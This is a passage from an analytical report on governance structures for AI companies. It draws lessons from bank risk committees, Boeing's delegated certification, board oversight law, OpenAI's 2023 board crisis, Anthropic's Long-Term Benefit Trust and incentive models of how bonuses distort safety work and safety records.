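- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks

They compared the index with tail risk, the danger of very large losses. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, about a dozen days a year. The typical bank's shares fell 4.7% on such days. When they compared banks with one another, a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher, a moderately large difference, had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the reduction was 13.2%. For the typical bank, the first reduction would bring the average fall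 on those days from 4.7% to about 4.4%, and the second would bring it to about 4.1%.

The pattern held in the financial crisis. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and better returns. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against assuming that the effects are as large in normal years.

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk officers, so a link between the two doesn't by itself show that the officers reduce risk. There are signs of this in the data, where banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes any permanent difference in caution, but not a change of attitude, such as a new fear of losses that makes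 a bank sell risky assets and promote its risk officer at the same time. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes did not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli accept that cause is very hard to establish.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules under it required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), used the law as a natural experiment. It compared banks that had to create these functions with banks that already had them. If the functions reduced risk, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to create them.

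After the law, risk fell both at banks that had to change to comply and at banks that already complied, and it fell slightly more at the latter. A second comparison, between banks just above the $10 billion threshold and smaller banks without a risk committee, also found no significant difference. The only clear effect was higher risk at banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer, where daily share-price volatility rose by about 23% of the median relative to the comparison group.

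These results come from very few banks. Of the 94 in the sample, only 14 had to create a committee and only four had to appoint a chief risk officer. A study of 14 banks could easily miss a reduction of 5% or 10%. The apparent rise at the other four is also doubtful, because banks that already had a chief risk officer had been hit harder by the crisis. Their risk had further to fall afterwards, which would make the four look worse by comparison. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant.

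They later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, as they report in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the versions, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. The published article, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, kept the original conclusion. The versions share much of the same data, so they are not 120 separate pieces of evidence, but they make a large benefit from the mandate unlikely.

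Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli defined a chief risk officer so broadly that every bank in their sample had one by 2008, so the differences they found during the crisis depended on the officer's rank and pay and on the committee's experience and activity. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether the post or committee existed. A bank can satisfy a law requiring the post by giving a mid-ranking executive a new title.

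The banks in the second study had also chosen not to create these posts until the law forced them to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues write that they can't tell whether a bank that sets up a committee voluntarily becomes safer. They also suggest that closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less of it and others to take more. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, whom they cite, found that banks increased their use of risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, perhaps because executives felt that someone else was now managing the risk.

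The two studies together suggest that requiring AI companies to have a risk officer or committee will achieve little if each company can decide how much power to give them. The studies can't show that more power would be enough. Both also measure risk mainly through share prices, which reflect losses to shareholders. An AI company can seriously harm outsiders without its shares falling much, so its risk officer might need more power than a bank's to have the same effect.

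### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had passed its safety certification, much of which Boeing's own employees had carried out.

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate part of its certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing, it authorised selected employees to confirm on its behalf that designs met its rules. Delegation is attractive because the people who know most about a new aircraft work for its manufacturer. But Boeing paid these employees and its managers could promote them, while the FAA relied on them to report bad news about the company.

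The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to AirInsight, the committee found several cases in which authorised employees failed to give the FAA important information about the aircraft. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA, and the design did not change adequately.

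Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure, while federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four. The committee called it inexcusable that Boeing withheld the result from the FAA and its customers, though no rule required the company to share it.

Some certifiers reported pressure before the crashes. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). The problem extended to suppliers. A Senate Commerce Committee document on whistleblowers' accounts describes an engineer who had to prepare General Electric engines for tests and also carry out those tests for the FAA.

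Independence also failed within the FAA. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. An authorised employee who took a concern to the FAA therefore could not be sure that anyone there would act on it.

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, which can't show how much delegation contributed compared with the poor design or the lack of pilot training. Manufacturers had certified many safe aircraft under similar arrangements. Still, the MAX showed that any auditor who checks only whether a company followed the rules will miss a danger that the rules don't cover. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, complained that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America.

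A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act for it, and bars manufacturers from interfering with their work. The law also created a panel of outside experts to examine safety culture and delegation at manufacturers such as Boeing. In February 2024 the panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations on Boeing. It found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganised the supervision of the employees authorised to act for the FAA, which gave managers fewer chances to interfere. The panel thought this an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate against these employees, especially through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to lay off first.

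An AI company's internal auditors could face the same problem if a product executive influenced their pay. Outside evaluators can face it too, because they may depend on the company for early access to its next model and could lose the next contract if they write a harsh report.

### How AI companies score on independent checks

AI companies' published frameworks contain few such checks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of twelve frameworks that scored each company on internal audit, outside audit and board oversight of risk. The revised version notes Anthropic's new policy. The table gives the scores for eight of the companies.

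| Company | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 10% or less |

No company did well in all three columns. OpenAI scored well for its board's safety committee, but its framework did not mention internal auditors, so the committee would have to know what to ask for. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit because it placed its framework under the company's existing audit procedures, but it did not make clear whether its auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

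Promises of outside audits were more common, though narrow. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, promised annual audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised a review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI's commitment covered its safeguards and security but not its framework as a whole. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all scored zero on that point.

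The second line was weak too. No company described a central team that coordinated all its AI risk work. Nvidia came closest, scoring 50% because it had teams that could intervene, but it left their exact roles unclear. Only G42 had a proper management risk committee. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on whether anyone had the job of challenging management's decisions.

A company may have internal auditors whom its framework never mentions, so the zeros don't prove that nobody checks, but they do mean that outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could fill these gaps more easily than gaps in risk measurement, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used such structures for decades. The bank studies are a reason for some caution, because adding the missing posts would raise a company's score even if the people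 in them had no power.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement on frontier models, the most capable AI models. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

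1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

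The scheme resembles the three lines model, with the outside auditor performing much of the third line's role. For Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which had all scored zero on internal audit, an internal team that reports to a board committee would be a real addition to their published commitments. But making the second-layer team responsible for repairs as well as checks may weaken it, because it could end up judging its own repairs. It would be safer for the first line to make the repairs and for the team to confirm that they work.

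The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, one company's auditor might spend months trying to break its safeguards while another's reads policy documents for a week, and both companies could say they had kept their promise.

The September text had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published deadlines for all six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

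The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The committee may therefore meet before it has an audit to read. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor who understands both AI and corporate controls, and a company in a hurry may choose a firm that already works for it.

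The government announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and a change in how companies compete would reduce the danger. The accord leaves open the possibility that governments will later write its measures into law.

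A promise without penalties can still have some effect. The chief executives signed this one in public, and journalists can ask each company in January for the name of its auditor. That pressure works much better on simple facts, such as a name or a date, than on the quality of an audit, which outsiders can't judge unless the company publishes the report.

### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois went further than the accord in July 2026, when it enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law also sets requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. California and New York have similar AI safety laws but require no independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts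 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can still impose security and confidentiality rules. The right of access matters because an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to share is in much the same position as a risk manager who sees only the final test report.

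Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for complying. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a narrower provision, under which the auditor examines compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, describes any failures and makes recommendations. The quoted wording is probably more reliable, and under it the auditor would mainly check whether the company had written and followed the required framework.

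The value of the audit therefore depends heavily on what the company commits to in its framework. An auditor can check whether a company kept a commitment to pause development when a model crosses a defined threshold, but a company that says only that it "may consider" a pause complies whatever it does. Skadden reports that a company can also change its framework, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expected a bad audit could still pass by loosening the commitment it was about to break and explaining why.

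## Boards, safety committees and trusts

An auditor who finds that an AI company has weakened a safety commitment needs to tell somebody who can overrule the executives. In most companies, only the board of directors can do that. The directors of the hypothetical bank could have demanded monthly figures on the chatbot's wrong answers, tied executives' bonuses to those figures, refused to approve the launch or, as a last resort, dismissed the chief executive. They did none of this, because they didn't know about the loan advice and never asked.

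Directors have little time. If the bank's board meets on eight days a year and spends half an hour on AI at each meeting, it spends four hours a year on a system that answers customers day and night. Directors also depend on management for information. Executives decide what goes into the board's papers, and a short summary of the AI strategy will leave out a risk officer's unanswered note. The board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive, which would be disproportionate over one chatbot. For most safety problems, directors have to ask for reports and attach conditions.

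The law limits how much the directors of an ordinary company can give up for safety. They can spend money on it if this protects the business, but they struggle to justify a large sacrifice that benefits only outsiders. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

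OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that gives directors more freedom to put safety first but does little to force them to. Delaware law requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, neither the statute nor the courts have specified how directors should strike this balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot.

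### The duty of oversight at Blue Bell and Boeing

Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, also requires directors to oversee the business. Under a standard that began with the Caremark case in 1996, directors breach this duty if they make no attempt to set up a system that brings problems to the board, or if they have a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. They must have acted in bad faith, so poor judgement alone isn't a breach.

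In 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, sold ice cream containing listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to raise money on terms that hurt its existing shareholders. One shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the board's records and sued. According to his complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination in the years before the deaths, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of these warnings.

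In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company's compliance with food rules did not show that its board was monitoring food safety. The directors had argued that the company had sanitation manuals and regular inspections, and that managers discussed operations at board meetings. But the company made only ice cream, so the court considered safety "mission critical" and required the directors to make a good-faith effort to create a board-level monitoring system. The court had to assume at that stage that the complaint was true, and the parties settled for $60 million in 2020 without a trial.

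Boeing's shareholders brought a similar case over the two 737 MAX crashes. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. The directors treated the first crash, in October 2018, largely as a public relations problem. They held their first call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the shareholders proceed with claims that the directors had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and that they ignored the warning from the first crash.

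That case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and to provide an ombudsman to hear concerns from employees who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf. The payment was small next to the roughly $20 billion that the crashes and the grounding cost the company. The board had already created a safety committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel still blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. A committee puts safety on the board's agenda, but it still depends on others to report what is happening in the factory.

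Such suits are very hard to win. The judge in Caremark called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders sue on behalf of the company, so they must first show why its board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. They must also produce specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can question any witnesses. Marchand and the Boeing shareholders obtained such facts by using their right to inspect company records. A 2025 change to Delaware law generally confines that right to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which makes it harder to obtain directors' candid emails.

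The duty is also easier to enforce when directors ignore illegality than when they ignore ordinary danger. SolarWinds, a software company, suffered a huge cyberattack in 2020, and shareholders alleged that its board had not discussed cybersecurity in more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed their suit in 2022, finding no bad faith and noting that the company had not broken any law on cybersecurity. An AI company's directors could once have made a similar defence, since few laws covered the safety of models. New rules in the European Union, California and Illinois weaken that defence. But a board that discusses AI safety every quarter and records this in its minutes will be difficult to sue successfully, even if the discussions achieve little.

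### Independent directors and workplace injuries

Reformers often propose more independent directors, who have no job at the company or business ties to it. These directors should find it easier than the chief executive's subordinates to reject a dangerous plan. But they may know less about the company's work and judge its managers by the most accessible numbers, which are usually financial.

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, tested these two possibilities with a natural experiment. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the stock-exchange rules that followed it required most listed American companies to have a majority of independent directors. Many already did, while others had to change their boards.

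One study found that workplace injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and that these companies became less likely to include workplace safety in executives' pay contracts. The proposed explanation is that outside directors want higher earnings now, and managers can raise them by spending less on safety. The change in pay contracts supports this explanation because it is one way a new board could have changed managers' behaviour.

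The paper's abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size. The companies that had to change may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and the same reforms imposed new accounting controls that took up money and managers' attention. Stricter directors might even have made managers record injuries they had previously left out, in which case the rise in recorded injuries would reflect better reporting.

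Some evidence from banks suggests the opposite. Banks that scored higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index of risk-function strength tended to have smaller extreme losses. Independent directors on the risk committee raised a bank's score only if they had worked in finance, and frequent committee meetings also raised it. Perhaps independence helps when directors understand the danger and have time to examine it. Neither result applies neatly to AI. Injuries to a company's own workers cost it money through compensation and lost time, whereas much of the harm from a model affects people outside the company, so a board that watches only earnings would have even less reason to prevent it.

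### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal freedom to put safety first than almost any other company's board. A nonprofit controlled the operating company, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and had no duty to make money for investors. The company advised investors to view their stake "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the operating company, learned of Altman's removal moments before the public.

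Fried and Reiter recount how the board lost control over the next five days. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. By Monday about 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to go too. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was among them. On 22 November the board announced Altman's return, and of the directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed.

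The directors kept all their legal powers, and no court or shareholder overruled them, but a nonprofit that controlled a company without staff could do little for AI safety. Microsoft's offer mattered most, because it let employees leave together without giving up their work. Many also held valuable shares in the company, which investors priced at more than $80 billion, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, calls such employees "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the social mission.

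The directors also made their position worse by not preparing their main investor or most of the staff, and by never giving a detailed public account of what Altman had done. An employee deciding whether to sign the letter knew what she would lose if the company collapsed, but not what the board was protecting her from. A board that dismissed a chief executive over a documented safety failure, with a successor ready, might do better.

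It is doubtful that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman mainly over safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board, which reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. Press accounts gave safety a larger role. The episode is therefore better evidence about a board's power to remove a chief executive than about its power to stop a dangerous model. Stopping a model would threaten employees' shares much less than the company's collapse would.

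Fried and Reiter argue that directors with a social mission may do too much, harming investors and their own cause. The more common worry is that such directors will do too little because investors and staff wear them down. Their examples are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the brand's social mission. The brand's owner, Unilever, lost billions in market value, then gave the licensee what it needed to sell there permanently. At OpenAI, Altman returned, while most of the directors who had removed him left, and several researchers known for their concern about safety left later.

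Two cases can't show how often this happens, and people leave AI companies for many reasons. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes. Still, the OpenAI case makes it hard to believe that a board can protect the public simply by having no duty to investors. Toner and McCauley later wrote in The Economist that AI companies must not govern themselves.

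### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose its conversion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new public benefit corporation, although it owned 26% of the shares at the conversion, compared with Microsoft's 27%. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any year, but this power is weak because the Foundation can choose the replacements.

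On safety and security, the company's charter goes further than the usual balancing rule by requiring directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general also required the Foundation to keep its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand additional safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The internal advisory group, by contrast, only makes recommendations to the chief executive.

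Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but left that September. In late 2025 it had four members. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and the others were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The chair cannot be a director of the company, though he can attend its board meetings, so at least one member has some distance from commercial decisions. The others had seats on both boards, so they would have to vote on the safety of a launch they had already discussed as company directors.

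Little is known about how the committee has used its powers. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety tests for the o1 model before release. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's accounts of the Astra pause in August 2026 did not say who ordered it. The public therefore can't tell whether executives respect the committee or whether it always agrees with them. The attorneys general can intervene if the committee neglects its mission, and they could at least ask to see its record.

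Fried thinks OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, though he says they are "probably not going to do anything crazy" soon (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Gioino also reports that Altman selected the current board. Directors who get on well with the chief executive are less likely to cause another crisis but may be slower to stop him.

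### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board through one special share, known as Class T. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

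The trust was slow to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that it had done so in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, an earlier appointee, left the board on 22 May, so for a time the trust had chosen only half of the six remaining directors. In October, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, were the members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The White House accord asks companies for an independent committee of this kind. Neither man is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan has long experience of deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell.

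Trustees' expertise matters because they have to judge whether directors understand the risks. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who left in April 2024 for a government job. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in 2026. Tino Cuéllar joined in January 2026 and later stepped down to work for Anthropic. His appointment may have been sensible, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its executives. Barring trustees from working for the company for a year or two after they step down would remove that incentive.

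In April 2026 the trust gained the right to regular briefings and new powers over outside reviews of Risk Reports. The trustees no longer have to rely entirely on what executives choose to send them, as part-time overseers usually do. But they still can't block a release on their own, except where the company's policy requires them to approve a report.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) describes the first confidential draft of its offering document, which left control with the trust. A later draft added another special share, Class F, which gives the seven co-founders together 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. The share has no fixed expiry date,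 but it lapses about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three.

The trust's share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). However, Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth director, and that the founders are likely to control the committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. If this account is right, the trust can fill three seats freely, but the founders may be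 able to block its choice for the fourth, which would give its appointees a majority.

### Whether shareholders can override the trust

Long before the listing, critics doubted that the trust could defy investors. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published how large that majority had to be. Even without a vote, trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid doing anything investors disliked. He asked the company to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an auditor read it.

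Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, replied in TIME that Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, held no voting shares and so would not count towards the majority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers, explains that the majority needed to override the trust would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of the charter before the listing, puts the threshold at 85% of the voting power from November 2025. Before that it was 75%, with a second route through separate majorities of the founders and preferred shareholders.

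Fried and Reiter defend the override, which they call a "kill switch". They think it makes the trust safer for investors and for its own mission, because trustees who know they can be overridden if they go too far will probably compromise before a crisis like OpenAI's. They accept that it also gives the trustees less power to protect the public. Their disagreement with Stein-Perlman is therefore mostly about whether trustees are more likely to be reckless or timid. Anthropic's trust has never publicly opposed the company's management, so its record doesn't show which is more likely.

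If the 85% rule still applies and counts the founders' new 50.1% share of the vote, outside investors can't abolish the trust by themselves, because they have at most 49.9%. This answers much of the original criticism about investors, but it also gives the founders a veto over any attempt to override the trust. To override it themselves, the founders would need a further 34.9% of the vote, which is about 70% of all the other votes.

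Trustees are most likely to need their powers when they disagree with the founders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), it is murky what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. Suppose the trust elected directors who wanted to hold back a profitable model for six months. The founders could not vote those directors out, but they could oppose the trust's choice for the seventh seat or threaten to leave, and many employees might follow them, as OpenAI's staff were ready to follow Altman. The directors would also have to consider that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within a year. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could probably afford one such delay.

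## Pay, promotion and targets

A board can't attend every launch meeting, but it decides what to pay the chief executive for, and executives do the same for the people below them. The hypothetical bank's product manager earned her bonus by launching the chatbot on time. Nobody told her to neglect questions about debt, but her time was limited and the bank rewarded her only for work that helped meet the launch date.

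### A bonus for speed and a bonus for safety

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks that compete for her attention, some of them harder to measure than others. In earlier economic models, the employee had a single task, so a larger bonus simply led to more work. With several tasks, a bonus also draws her attention towards the ones it rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may drill the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity and clear writing.

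Suppose a manager divides her effort between speed, e₁, and safety, e₂. Her bonus pays α₁ for each unit of speed and α₂ for each unit of safety. Her fatigue and lost free time total ½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂. The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the one before. The last term means that, when k is positive, working harder on speed also makes each hour of safety work more tiring.

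She adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it pays. For speed, that happens when α₁ = e₁ + k·e₂, and for safety, when α₂ = e₂ + k·e₁. Solving the two equations gives her effort on each task:

- e₁ = (α₁ − kα₂)/(1 − k²)
- e₂ = (α₂ − kα₁)/(1 − k²)

The pay rate for speed has a minus sign in the formula for safety effort, so a bigger speed bonus reduces safety work. If k = 0.5, the speed rate is 1 and the safety rate is 0.5, the employee's speed effort is 1 and her safety effort is zero. The safety bonus has no effect because her work on speed has already raised the cost of the first unit of safety work to 0.5, which is exactly what the bonus pays. If the firm halves the speed rate and keeps the safety rate the same, her safety effort rises to one third.

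The firm loses some speed by cutting the speed bonus, since her effort on speed also falls to one third. It could get the same safety effort by keeping the speed rate at 1 and raising the safety rate to 0.75, which would reduce her speed effort only to about 0.83. That is the better choice if the firm can measure safety well. If it can't, the larger safety bonus may improve the measured result without improving safety, and the firm has to pay people extra for the risk of losing their bonus to a noisy measure. The firm can cut the speed bonus without measuring safety.

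Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate an extreme case of this reasoning with a builder who renovates a house. The customer can easily check whether the work finished on time, but not whether the builder took care. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract in their model pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing early. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide their effort as the customer asks.

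The simple formulas assume that the manager chooses her efforts once, that her pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, and that she cares only about her pay and her own effort. They also assume that k lies between 0 and 1. If a formula gives a negative number, she does none of that work. A manager who worries about customers would do some safety work even if her pay didn't reward it. The two tasks may also help each other, which makes k negative. For example, good automated tests can let engineers release sooner and also catch faults, and a speed bonus would then increase safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom think their model best suits pay over a year or less, in work where results build up from steady effort. It is a poorer guide to rare disasters that may come years after the decision that caused them.

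The fast-food business provides some support for the model. The owner of a franchised restaurant typically keeps at least 90% of any extra sales, while the manager of a similar restaurant owned by the chain usually gets no bonus for sales or profit. According to the model, a strong incentive to sell is less dangerous for the owner, who will suffer if the restaurant deteriorates. There may be other explanations. Most employees of AI companies are closer to the hired manager than to the owner.

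The model also implies that a firm should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and pay strong bonuses only in the first. Where the firm can't measure performance, it can use rules instead of bonuses. An AI company could pay product staff partly for launches, give its testers fixed salaries, and forbid any launch before the tests are complete. This only partly works, because by the time testers see an AI model, product staff have already made many of the design choices that determine how safe it is.

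### How a target corrupts the count

A bonus can also lead people to improve the record without improving the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Safety records are even easier to improve this way, because the people eligible for the bonus often decide what is recorded.

Suppose a firm has 40 near misses in a year and its staff report 80% of them, so the firm records 32. The next year it offers every team a bonus for recording few near misses. There are 40 again, but staff report only 30% of them, so the firm records 12 and its managers can announce a 62.5% improvement although the danger hasn't changed. Even if the number of near misses doubled to 80, the firm would record 24 and appear to have improved by a quarter. It would also know nothing about the other 56, any of which might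 have revealed the risk of a serious accident.

*Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, 2013) describes an extreme case. The Shaw Group maintained nuclear plants for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, and received bonuses for low injury rates. Its safety manager, Walter Cardin, misrecorded more than 80 injuries between 2004 and 2006, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and the company collected over $2.5 million based on his figures. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2012, and a judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison. The company had already paid back twice the bonuses.

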